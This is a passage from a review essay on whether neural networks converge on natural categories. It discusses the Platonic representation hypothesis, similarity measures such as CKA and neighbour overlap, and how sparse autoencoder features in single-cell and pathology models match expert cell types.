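Conventionalists, by contrast, have trouble explaining why people's categories agree so closely. They can point to overlapping interests, but Ludwig thinks the match is too close for that. He imagines someone who classifies animals only by how likely they are to attack and how to behave when meeting one. This person would arguably still pick out jaguars, despite using none of a zoologist's criteria, because a jaguar's traits occur together. The example is weaker than the field data, since someone who cared only about danger might well group jaguars with pumas. But the Tzeltal arrived at vertebrate categories that mostly match the scientific ones without using genetics.

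Ludwig's account builds on Slater's idea of stable property clusters. Some clusters hold together only locally. The Tzeltal category *tsa' wakax* covers small brownish mushrooms with gills and thin stalks that grow on grassland between June and October. A few of these traits may be enough to predict the rest in the highlands of Chiapas, but probably not elsewhere. The traits that bats and birds share go together almost everywhere, but zoologists have little use for a category that combines the two. Folk and scientific classifications converge when a cluster is both stable and useful across all the groups that classify, as with jaguars. Ludwig borrows Franklin-Hall's term "bottleneck" for these cases, and accepts that the investigator has to choose which groups to include.

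By this standard, "neuron" is probably a category like "jaguar", while a category of killer T cells that included both CD4 and CD8 cells might be like one that groups bats with birds.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues make the best-known claim that neural networks converge in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They found that as vision and language models get larger, the two increasingly represent the same things as similar, even though one learns from images and the other from text. They suggest that the models are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". A photograph of a dog and a sentence about the dog both result from the same event, so a network that models either one well enough should end up modelling the event.

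This goes further than the natural latent theorems, because it predicts that networks will both have the same information and arrange it in the same way.

Different networks use different coordinates, so researchers compare the relations between inputs instead of the raw activations. One popular measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each input i, it takes the k closest inputs in network A and the k closest in network B, and calculates the share that appear in both:

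sᵢ = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, is 3. A CD8 T cell's nearest neighbours are cells 12, 40 and 77 in one network and cells 12, 77 and 91 in the other. Two of the three match, so this cell scores 0.67. The overall score is the average over all cells. Two unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1) by chance, where n is the number of cells.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Each network produces a table K of these similarities, and after adjusting both tables to have an average of zero in every row and column, researchers calculate:

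CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / ( ‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖ )

The top line multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products. The bottom line scales the result so that identical tables score 1.

Neither measure refers to any category, so two networks could get a perfect score on both without having anything that corresponds to "dog". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related criticism that, without a stronger account of what determines a representation's content, anyone relying on the hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation.

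### What the critics found

Huh and colleagues tested 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia, with k set to 10. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. When networks have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs, even unrelated ones get CKA scores well above zero. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck.

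Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions among the images, recalculating the best score each time, and counting only the part of the real score above a level that shuffled scores rarely reached. Across 204 pairs of models, this lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

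Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with many more candidate neighbours. With the original 1,024 pairs, an image model and a language model scored 0.135, meaning they shared on average between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million candidates, the score fell to 0.008. Given a picture of a car, the image model might now find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the number of neighbours compared was always 1% of the candidates, the agreement between image and language models stayed stable.

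Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. However, another of their results shows that agreement doesn't simply decline as the comparison becomes finer. When they checked how well models agreed in ranking pairs of photographs by similarity, image and text models reached 77–85% of the agreement between vision models within single categories, compared with 51–58% across all the photographs. They also tested whether the original trend, in which language models became more like vision models as they improved, had continued in newer language models. It partly had on two older benchmarks, but not on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

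*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these findings conflict less than they seem to, because the measures differ in strength. If two networks agree about all distances, they must agree about neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. The paper attributes the fall in neighbour overlap at least partly to scale, because adding candidates while keeping k fixed tests agreement over shorter distances.

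Shi and colleagues also found that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between model size and CKA into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the correlation stayed positive. It is therefore still unclear whether networks are converging on the same overall arrangement.

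*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported that networks share some overall structure, based on the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. But this set always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the networks shared. The measure therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour test.

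Geneformer and scGPT both learn from RNA counts, so comparing them is more like comparing two vision models than comparing a vision model with a language model. We might still expect them to agree more readily on separating T cells from neurons than on subdividing T cells.

### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

Scientific models offer a test further from everyday human categories. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations in the last hidden layer of 59 models given the same structures. Most of the models were trained on molecules, materials or proteins.

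Some models read a molecule as a string of text that lists its atoms and bonds, and others read the atoms' positions in space. Their representations were more alike than any reported for vision and language models. This makes sense because the molecules in the test were small and close to their most stable shapes, so the strings contained most of the relevant information. RNA counts and surface proteins are less interchangeable than these strings and positions, so we should expect less agreement between networks trained on one and networks trained on the other.

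The study also provides some evidence that matter can be described with few numbers. The models' representations have hundreds of dimensions or more, but about five numbers were enough to describe how they varied across a set of small molecules, and about ten across more varied materials. The figures were similar for models with very different designs.

As materials models became better at predicting energy, their representations became more like those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. MACE-OFF was an exception. It predicted the energies of small molecules accurately but represented them differently from the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it learned a solution that doesn't generalise, and note that one of the other models does much better on a broader chemical benchmark. They may be right, but the convergence claim becomes hard to refute if every accurate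 outlier is treated as a failure to generalise.

Edamadaka and colleagues also found convergence among models that performed poorly. When they tested materials models on large molecules unlike those in the training data, nearly all did badly, yet their representations contained almost the same information because they all left out the same things.

None of these comparisons tested whether the models' groupings match chemists' categories. The closest equivalent for single-cell models is *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026), which found that scGPT and Geneformer arrange genes in broadly similar ways but did not compare how they arrange cell types.

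### A taxonomy with a known origin

Species are an easier case than cell types, because biologists largely agree that a correct classification by descent reflects the order in which lineages split. In 2025, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire looked for this structure in Evo 2, a network trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from across the tree of life. They found that its activations for different bacteria lie on a curved surface, and distances along the surface reflect how closely the species are related.

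Evo 2 learns from DNA, which carries a record of descent. When a lineage splits, both branches inherit the same DNA and then accumulate separate mutations. If each branch changes 1% of its letters every million years, two species that split three million years ago will differ at about 6% of positions, and two that split six million years ago at nearly 12%. Biologists use such differences to reconstruct the evolutionary tree, so Evo 2 is trained on the same kind of evidence they use. Bacteria also exchange genes, which makes the pattern less regular, but it still holds overall.

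Cells in a body also have a family tree, but RNA counts are a poor record of which cell came from which, as the worm's IL1 and IL2 neurons show. Some cells change type, whereas a species can't turn back into its ancestor. And biologists disagree about whether cells should be classified by descent.

The Evo 2 result has limits even for species. Evo 2's developers included tags with each organism's lineage in part of the training data, so the network wasn't fully independent of the experts' taxonomy. The network matched a continuous measure of relatedness, which doesn't determine where one genus ends and the next begins, so it could represent the whole tree correctly without supporting the named ranks.

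### Agreement from shared data

The main alternative to the natural abstraction hypothesis is that learners agree because they have similar data, instruments and training methods. People photograph the same sorts of things they write about, so a vision model and a language model could converge on categories that reflect human interests rather than the structure of the world.

There is good evidence that training data and model design both affect how similar models are. Edamadaka and colleagues found that on familiar materials, models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than models with the same design but different data. On unfamiliar molecules, the reverse was true. Language models can also score as similar before any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, of 0.864 between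 models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, so a high score doesn't show that networks have learned the same things.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that three reliably grouped associated concepts, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms with different wording. This pattern would make sense if the models had mostly learned which words appear together in their data, but four models are too few to settle it.

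Defenders of convergence can reply that broader data should remove these effects. A quirk of one dataset will be absent from others, so a network trained on all of them should keep only what they have in common. UMA Medium gives this some support, because it was trained on five datasets and other models became more like it as they improved. But it was far larger than the other materials models, so its size may explain part of the result.

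Combining datasets averages out only the effects that differ between them. Suppose each laboratory's methods shift the measured activity of a gene by a random amount with a variance of 1. Averaging over 100 laboratories reduces the variance to 0.01. But if all 100 laboratories use a procedure that raises the gene's activity by 2 units, the average will still be 2 units too high. Many single-cell laboratories break up tissue to separate the cells, which stresses them and destroys some fragile kinds. With more data from the same procedure, networks would learn these side effects more consistently.

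A better test would study the same kinds of cells with different instruments. Research on the mouse retina comes close, because studies of its anatomy, function and gene activity found about the same number of neuron types. The groups themselves could still differ, but it would be a strange coincidence if all three methods had produced this number by mistake. T cells are harder to test this way, because a network trained on surface proteins and one trained on RNA could draw the boundary between CD4 and CD8 T cells differently even if the boundary is real.

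## How a match is measured and how often features match cell types

Two networks can represent the same cells as similar without either having a feature that matches a cell type defined by experts. Researchers look for such a feature by comparing the features inside a single network with the cells' labels. They have used several definitions of a match, and the same feature can match a cell type under one definition but not another.

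### Four tests of a match

The most lenient test is decoding. A researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each cell's label from the network's activations. If the probe does well on new cells, the activations contain information about the label, which is all that the natural latent theorems can guarantee. But a probe can combine hundreds of features, none of which has to represent the cell type by itself.

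The stricter tests examine one feature at a time. A feature is enriched in a cell type if it is active more often in that type's cells than in other cells. It is specific to the type if most of the cells that activate it belong to the type. It matches the type one to one if it is active in nearly all of the type's cells and few others, and no other category fits it better.

Twelve invented cells and two invented features show the difference:

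| Cells | Expert label | Equipped to kill | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | CD8 T cell | Yes | Active | – |
| 4–6 | CD8 T cell | No | – | Active |
| 7 | CD4 T cell | Yes | Active | – |
| 8–10 | CD4 T cell | No | – | – |
| 11–12 | B cell | No | – | – |

A probe that predicts "CD8 T cell" whenever either feature is active gets 11 of the 12 cells right, so decoding works well. Feature A is active in three of the six CD8 cells and only one of the other six, so it is enriched. Three of the four cells that activate it are CD8 T cells, so it is 75% specific, which is enough under the 70% rule that Claye and colleagues use. But it misses half of the CD8 cells, and it is active in exactly the cells that are equipped to kill. It therefore fails the one-to-one test for "CD8 T cell" and passes it for "killer cell", so a researcher who checked only specificity would have misnamed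 it.

The lenient tests are also easy to pass by accident. If CD8 T cells make up 5% of a dataset, a probe that never predicts them is 95% accurate. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that foundation models' apparent success at labelling cells depends strongly on the balance between cell types and on how fine the labels are.

Enrichment tests can produce many false matches because they involve so many comparisons. A dictionary of 5,000 features and a list of 45 cell types give 225,000 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold more than 11,000 of them would look enriched by chance even if none were. Kendiukhov corrected for this and still found at least one significant link to known biology for 52.4% of Geneformer's features, though the links were to sets of genes, not to cell types. Specificity ignores coverage, so a feature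 active in just one CD8 T cell out of thousands, and in no other cell, would be 100% specific.

### Features in scGPT and scVI

Claye and colleagues looked for cell types in scGPT and in scVI, a smaller network that compresses each cell's profile into 50 numbers and rebuilds the profile from them. They trained SAEs on the whole-cell embeddings of immune cells. Their main analysis used a dictionary of 5,000 features for scGPT, with 80 active in each cell, and one of 500 for scVI, with 8 active. Both dictionaries rebuilt the embeddings almost perfectly.

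A feature counted as specific to a cell type if at least 70% of the cells that activated it had that label. A large proportion of the features in both networks met this standard, but few can be one-to-one matches, at least in scGPT. Its dictionary has 4,381 working features and the dataset has 45 types, so if even a quarter of the features were specific, each type would have about 24 on average. At most one of those could be a one-to-one match for the type.

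The team then worked out which genes activate a feature. They took the ten cells that activated it most strongly and found the three most similar cells to each that did not activate it. They replaced the active cell's gene values one at a time with those of a similar cell and recorded how much the feature weakened. This is more informative than listing the genes that are more active in the feature's cells, because some of those genes may not affect the feature.

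An immunologist used these genes to try to interpret 20 features from each network, in a blinded comparison with 20 single neurons (individual numbers in the embedding) from each. The features were easier to interpret. One scVI feature was named "cytotoxic lymphocyte", a category that includes both natural killer cells and killer T cells, so it is closer to the feature in the opening case than to any of the seven labels.

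Another name, "myocytes", is odd because myocytes are muscle cells and the dataset is supposed to contain immune cells. Perhaps some RNA from the surrounding muscle got into the droplets, or some muscle cells had the wrong label. Either way, an expert could easily recognise the feature even though it would reflect a flaw in the data.

Naming features also took judgement. For one scVI feature, the most influential gene was GZMB, which killer cells use heavily. The immunologist decided that the feature probably represented plasmacytoid dendritic cells, which are best known for alerting the immune system to viruses, but noted that some of the genes didn't fit. The name is plausible because these dendritic cells also use GZMB, but a less specialised reader might have thought the feature represented killer cells.

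Nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either the immunologist or an automated search for known biological pathways. Claye and colleagues suggest that some may reflect biology that nobody has described yet. Limits of the tools could also explain some of the missing interpretations. The pathway database doesn't link 270 of scGPT's 1,200 input genes, or 5,113 of scVI's 8,000, to any biological process, and the immunologist had to look up some references outside the software. Some of the features may also be noise. The sample was also small enough that if 10 of 20 features are uninterpretable, the share in the whole dictionary could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%.

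An unnamed feature could still match a cell type. Several of the named features instead represented processes, such as the release of signals that attract other cells.

The decoding results differed from the immunologist's assessment. A linear classifier given scGPT's features chose the right label out of seven for 86% of cells, and one given the raw neurons did so for 87%, so the SAE had lost little information about cell type. But the neurons were much harder to interpret than the features, and the decoding test did not detect this difference.

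Most of the errors may come from the overlap between two labels, "monocyte" and "classical monocyte". The test set had equal numbers of each of the seven labels, so a classifier that guessed at random between these two and made no other errors would score 6/7, or 86%. The overlap could therefore produce a shortfall of this size, though the errors may have been elsewhere.

### Cell types in images of tissue

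*A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) introduces BioScore, a benchmark that is close to a one-to-one test. It covers 11 image networks, eight trained on microscope slides of stained tissue and three on natural images such as photographs. None received gene counts, so they are more independent of single-cell biology than scGPT is.

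The benchmark uses 27 tissue slices, some healthy and some cancerous, from 13 organs. Each slice has a stained image and a record of where individual RNA molecules lay. The team cut the images into about 112,000 square patches, each 120 micrometres wide. A patch that size can hold dozens of cells, so BioScore compares features with the contents of small areas of tissue rather than with single cells.

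The team trained an SAE on each network's embeddings of the patches. Larger networks have larger dictionaries, which would make chance matches more likely, so the team combined each network's features into 3,000 groups. They then mapped each of 52 cell identities, which are cell types defined by marker genes. A patch scores highly for an identity if all of that identity's marker genes are more active than expected from the patch's total RNA. A score of 2 means about four times the expected activity.

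For each identity s, BioScore picks the group g with the highest quality:

Q(g, s) = ρ(g, s) − λ U(g, s)

Here ρ(g, s) is the correlation between the group's activity and the identity's map. U is the impurity, which measures how far the group also follows other identities, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some overlap is harmless. If T cells and B cells tend to live in the same places, a group that follows T cells will correlate with B cells too. A group that followed s plus unrelated noise would have a correlation with another identity s′ of ρ(s, s′) × ρ(g, s), so only the excess over this counts:

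U(g, s) = √( average over s′ of [ ρ(g, s′) − ρ(s, s′) ρ(g, s) ]₊² )

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero.

The twelve cells above show how this works, if "CD8 T cell" and "killer cell" are the only two identities. Feature A has a correlation of 0.35 with "CD8 T cell" and 1 with "killer cell", and the two identities have a correlation of 0.35 with each other. For "CD8 T cell", the expected overlap is 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.125, and the impurity is 0.875. With λ set to 3, as in BioScore, the quality is 0.35 − 3 × 0.875, or about −2.3. For "killer cell", the impurity is 0 and the quality is 1, so the formula correctly assigns the feature to "killer cell".

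The penalty is much weaker in the real benchmark because U averages over all the other identities that share a slice of tissue with s. Suppose a group follows a neighbouring identity perfectly, and the two identities have a correlation of 0.5. If the group has no excess overlap with the other 50 identities, its quality for the wrong identity is still 0.18. A low positive score can therefore come from a feature that represents something else.

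All eight pathology networks scored between 0.299 and 0.371 on average, and the three natural-image networks scored between 0.214 and 0.232. The gap between the families is many times larger than the variation between repeated SAE training runs, so training on tissue helps. Noise in the RNA counts makes a perfect score of 1 unattainable, but even allowing for that, the best network is far from having one clean feature group for each identity.

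Penalising impurity changed the matches but barely changed the order of the networks. Without the penalty, the 52 identities matched only 34 to 43 distinct groups, depending on the network, because some groups were the best match for several identities. With the penalty at λ = 3, they matched 46 to 51. This is good evidence that correlation alone overstates how many separate concepts a network has. It is weaker evidence that the networks have nearly 52, because Vilars and colleagues set λ at the point where the number of distinct groups stopped rising.

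They also trained probes, which allows a direct comparison between decoding and one-to-one matching. For the 27 identities clearly present in at least two slices, the probes' predictions had an average correlation with the maps of 0.33 to 0.54, depending on the network. For the best single groups, the average was 0.21 to 0.37. So the networks contain a good deal of information about cell identities that no single group captures.

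Single groups sometimes did better than the probe. For the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, the best group in a network called Virchow had a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.29 for the probe. One reason may be that the probe was tested on slices it hadn't trained on, whereas BioScore chooses the best of 3,000 groups on the same patches it uses for the score, which probably makes its matches look somewhat better than they are.

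Surprisingly, the best groups in the natural-image networks followed T cells with correlations of 0.52 to 0.65, compared with 0.51 to 0.73 in the pathology networks. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* found features that tracked the number of lymphocytes, the family that includes T cells and B cells, in a pathology network but not in a natural-image one. BioScore suggests that this difference is not general. A network trained on photographs is unlikely to have a concept of a T cell, but it may have one for a texture, such as many small dark dots packed together, which is how lymphocytes look in a stained lymph node. The correlation can't distinguish between the two concepts, because in these slices both apply to the same patches.

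Some other immune cells matched poorly in every network. For mast cells and one kind of natural killer cell, the average correlation in the pathology networks was 0.04 or less. Vilars and colleagues suspect that many immune cells are too small and scattered to influence a patch's embedding much.

### Choosing the 52 identities

BioScore's reference list also reflects decisions about what counts as a cell type. The team started with 1.78 million entries in CellMarker, a database that links genes to cell types in published papers. They kept sets of at least three marker genes that two or more papers supported, which left 643 sets. They then removed sets whose genes the RNA measurements didn't cover and sets that never showed up strongly in the tissue. Fibroblasts, the main cells of connective tissue, and hepatocytes, the main cells of the liver, were excluded because their main markers were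 missing. Immune cells, whose markers were well covered, make up 31 of the 52 identities.

In the last step, Vilars and colleagues merged marker sets whose maps had an average correlation of at least 0.6, which left 55 groups before the final selection. A threshold of 0.2 would have left 24, and 0.8 would have left 93. The choice resembles the resolution setting in clustering, and it affects T cells in particular. At 0.5, CD8 T cells merge with regulatory T cells, which are mostly CD4 cells. The team chose 0.6 because lower values combined cells with visibly different locations and higher values produced near-duplicates. The choice is reasonable, but it also makes the one-to-one test easier to pass, because merging removes the identities that would be hardest to tell apart.

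Merging can also hide an ambiguity. The markers of mesothelial cells, which line the body's cavities, were active in the same places as those of ovarian cancer cells. The team kept only the cancer identity, so a network with a feature for mesothelial markers would count as having a feature for ovarian cancer.

The panel couldn't settle the opening case because it defines "cytotoxic T cell" by a CD8 gene together with several genes for killing, and has no separate identity for CD8 T cells in general or for killer cells in general. A feature for either group would partly match the "cytotoxic T cell" identity, and BioScore couldn't show which group the feature represented.

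### Which genes a probe relies on

A probe can succeed for the wrong reasons, such as by detecting which laboratory processed the cell. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* by tracing each prediction back to the genes. They trained linear probes on scGPT and on Cell2Sentence, a family of language models that read a cell as a list of gene names ordered by activity. Their blood dataset had about 61,000 cells, labeled by 4 broad types and 22 subtypes, 13 of which were kinds of T cell.

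On a test set of about 9,000 blood cells, no network's probe made more than five mistakes in identifying the broad types. The probes were less accurate on the subtypes. This fits the pattern from the last section, in which networks agreed more on broad categories than on fine ones.

To trace a prediction, the method starts with the probe's score for the predicted type and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides the score among the inputs according to how much each contributed, until every gene has a share, which can be positive or negative. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then ranked the genes by their shares and found known marker genes near the top far more often than in a ranking by gene activity. For the subtypes, markers also ranked higher when the probe was right than when it was wrong.

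This is fairly good evidence that the probes rely on biology and not mainly on laboratory effects. It is weaker evidence that the networks share the experts' concepts, because the markers weren't fully independent of the data. The team took candidate markers from five published sources, then assessed how well each one distinguished the labelled types in this same dataset. An accurate probe would probably use such genes whatever concepts the network had.

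In another experiment relevant to the opening case, they took pairs of T-cell subtypes that share two marker genes and measured how those genes influenced the choice between the subtypes. CD4 and CD8 effector memory cells, for example, share CCL5 and GZMA, and GZMA encodes another protein that killer cells use. The shared genes had almost no influence by themselves but much more in combination with the rest of the cell's genes. In the largest Cell2Sentence model, they tended to favour CD8, probably because they appear much more often in CD8 cells. The probe therefore seems to use killing-related genes as evidence of lineage. It can classify most CD8 T cells correctly this way even if the network represents killing and not lineage.

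These probes used each network's final layer, so a failure wouldn't show that the network lacks a concept. *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Civale, Semeraro and colleagues, 2026) compared layers on a different task, the effects of switching off genes in CD4 T cells. In one network, the first layer worked best for resting cells, while almost the last layer worked best for cells two days after activation.

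### What simple methods can do without a network

Decoding a cell type from a network's activations is impressive only if the cell type is hard to decode directly from the gene counts, and often it isn't. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) compared several foundation models with methods that use little more than ranking, averaging and linear algebra.

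Their simplest method, scTOP, ranks the genes within each cell and converts the ranks to a standard scale. It averages the labelled cells of each type to get a reference profile, then measures how much of each reference profile a new cell contains. Similar types have overlapping profiles, so their scores need a correction. Suppose the CD4 and CD8 profiles both have length one and an overlap of 0.8. A cell identical to the CD8 profile would score 1 for CD8 and 0.8 for CD4. The method multiplies the scores by the inverse of the matrix of overlaps, which changes them to 1 and 0. The procedure needs no tuning.

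Souza and Mehta first tested whether labels from one species could identify cells in another, using seven cell types from the testes of eight mammals. They report macro F1, which scores each type on both missed cells and false alarms, then averages those scores so that rare types count as much as common ones. scTOP scored 0.679. Geneformer, the best of the foundation models, scored 0.639, and TranscriptFormer, trained on more than 100 million cells, scored 0.515.

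On human cells, the simple approach scored slightly lower than TranscriptFormer, 0.887 against 0.911. The task covered 26 tissues, some with dozens of closely related types, and scTOP alone wasn't good enough. Souza and Mehta added steps to select informative genes and remove noise, and replaced the reference profiles with a linear classifier. Most of the remaining gap came from a few types with very similar gene activity. Blood and lymph nodes, which contain many varieties of T cell, were among the hardest tissues for both approaches. So if large networks do learn something extra about cell types, it may mostly concern the closely related types that biologists also find hard to separate.

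Simple methods work here partly because the data have a simple shape. If cells lay on a tightly curved surface, like a rolled-up carpet, two cells could be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. Souza and Mehta compared straight-line distance with distance along the surface, which they estimated by stepping from each cell to its near neighbours. The two distances had a correlation above 0.9 in the human testis data, so the surface there is nearly flat. The correlation was lower in some other tissues, down to 0.55 in the ear.

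This weakens the common inference that a matching feature reflects something the network worked out. If a single direction in the gene counts already separates T cells from B cells, a network could pass it along almost unchanged, and an SAE would then find a "T cell" feature. The feature would be real, but its structure would have come from the data. A fair control would be to train the same SAE on the ranked gene counts, or on the activations of an untrained network, and to credit the trained network only with matches that the control doesn't produce.

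The result is more encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which roughly predicts that cell types would be prominent enough in the data for very different methods to recover them. However, scTOP and the linear classifiers learned from labelled cells, so their results show that the experts' categories are easy to recover from labelled examples. They don't show whether a model trained without labels would learn those categories rather than others, such as "killer cell", which might be just as easy to recover.

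Souza and Mehta limit their conclusion to current datasets and benchmarks and accept that harder tasks, such as following cells through development, may need larger models.

### Labels made from the same kind of data

All of these tests treat the expert labels as correct. As *Hypergraph representations of single-cell RNA sequencing data for improved cell clustering* points out, most of those labels come from clustering by gene activity, so a network trained on gene activity has a built-in advantage in matching them. The agreement may show only that two methods found the same patterns in the same kind of data.

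Claye and colleagues also trained SAEs on a second dataset, the Cross-tissue Immune Cell Atlas, to see whether the same features would reappear. In *Cross-tissue immune cell analysis reveals tissue-specific features in humans* (2022), Domínguez Conde, Xu and colleagues labelled the atlas's cells with CellTypist, a linear classifier they had trained on gene activity from 19 earlier datasets, and then refined the labels by hand. A linear probe that recovers these labels is largely recovering the output of another linear classifier, so its success was close to guaranteed.

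Some benchmarks use labels from an algorithm instead of an expert. *GAHIB* presents a new method for representing cells and tests it on 53 datasets against labels from the Leiden clustering algorithm. The paper acknowledges that this test is circular and that 47 of the datasets have no curated labels.

The choice of reference labels can affect scores. *Beyond benchmarking* examined methods that divide tissue into regions by gene activity and location. For one set of mouse embryos, the reference labels came from a method built on Leiden, and two programs that use Leiden got the highest average scores. In the same paper, scores on one tissue rose substantially when the reference had three layers instead of nine.

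Scoring against circular labels can rank a better network below a worse one. Suppose surface proteins show that 50 of 100 T cells are CD8 and 50 are CD4, and that clustering by RNA puts 10 of the 100 in the wrong group. A network that reproduces the clusters exactly scores 100% against the cluster labels, while one that recovers every cell's true lineage scores 90%, because its correct answers for the 10 misplaced cells count as errors.

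BioScore has less of this problem because the networks take images as input and are scored against RNA data. The cell identities still come largely from single-cell studies, so BioScore tests whether images reveal the categories that gene activity suggests, not whether those categories are correct.

Other labels are more independent. One benchmark in *Hypergraph representations of single-cell RNA sequencing data for improved cell clustering* mixes cells from different lung cancer cell lines, and the source of each cell is known. This avoids the circularity, but nobody disputes the difference between two cell lines, so the benchmark can't help with a contested type. Labels from surface proteins are more useful for T cells. *Secuer*, a 2022 paper on a clustering method, treats these labels as the gold standard and labels from software and manual annotation as silver. A network trained on RNA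 would probably match the gold labels less well, because RNA and protein levels often differ. But if one of its features did separate cells by CD4 and CD8 protein, the labeling method could not explain the match.

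## When features divide a cell type or leave it out

A mismatch between a network's features and the experts' labels can come from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), even if the network and the labels are both sound. The SAE may split one cell type across several narrow features, or it may have no feature for it. Real biology can produce the same results. So before concluding that a network sorts cells differently from immunologists, a researcher needs to know what a different SAE would find in the same network.

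### Why larger dictionaries have narrower features

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrow features often replace a broad one. They call this feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the example of a "math" feature that splits into others such as "algebra" and "geometry". In one SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2, they found separate features for words that start with a capital L and words that start with a small l. They don't consider this a problem in itself, because both features are easy to recognise and either level of detail may be useful.

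An SAE can split a cell type that has no real subtypes. Suppose the activations of CD8 T cells have the form (2, y), where y varies smoothly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the SAE can use only one feature per cell. With a single direction for all the cells, the average squared error is about 0.083. With two directions that each cover half the range, it is about 0.021, and with four it is about 0.005. Each doubling cuts the error to roughly a quarter, so an SAE with spare features will tend to keep dividing the cells even though they form one continuous group.

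Raising the resolution in Leiden clustering has a similar effect, and in both methods the number of groups partly depends on a setting the analyst chose. But clustering puts each cell in exactly one group, while a cell can activate many features, so a larger dictionary can also combine concepts that a smaller one represented separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, so describing a blue square would take two features. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, so it would take only one.

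The equivalent for T cells would be a small dictionary with features for "CD4", "CD8", "resting" and "activated", and a larger one with features such as "activated CD8 T cell". In a top-k SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features active, replacing two active features with one merged feature leaves room for another detail. A researcher who saw only the larger dictionary might report four cell types and miss that they combine two simpler distinctions.

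Leask and colleagues looked for merged features by training a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. They rebuilt each of 49,152 feature directions from the language model GPT-2 using about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the pieces, another language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so many features may contain something the breakdown missed. The same method could test whether an "activated CD8 T cell" feature is made of a CD8 direction and an activation direction.

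### A simulation with known answers

It is hard to tell how many features a real network should have. Schuster (2025), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, avoided this problem by simulating cells. Each simulated cell starts with random values for a set of core programs. Batch effects, which represent differences between laboratory runs, alter these values first, followed by factors specific to each cell type. The altered values determine the gene counts. Schuster trained networks to compress and rebuild these counts, then trained SAEs on the compressed versions.

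In a small version of the simulation, the number of features per true variable in the top-k SAEs grew roughly exponentially with dictionary size, whatever the value of k. The true variables didn't change, so the extra features were redundant. SAEs that penalise activity, instead of fixing the number of active features, struck a better balance between recovering the variables and avoiding duplicates. The best of these had one to five features per variable, but the result depended heavily on the size of the penalty.

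Simulated cells are much simpler than real ones, so these numbers don't carry over directly. But they show that a top-k SAE can divide a variable that has no parts, and Kendiukhov used top-k SAEs on real cells, as did Claye and colleagues. Schuster also chose a large dictionary for real bone marrow cells, with 10,000 features for an embedding of 20 numbers, and accepted redundant features in order to miss less.

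### Different runs find different features

An SAE's features also depend on its random initial weights, which programmers control with a number called a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They then matched features one-to-one between the two SAEs in each pair to maximize the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if both its encoder weights and its decoder direction matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

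In SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on the language model Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared. Only 30% were shared in SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

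Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced it. Top-k SAEs also overlapped less than SAEs that penalise activity. If this holds for single-cell networks, a surprising subtype reported from one large top-k dictionary comes from one of the less repeatable methods.

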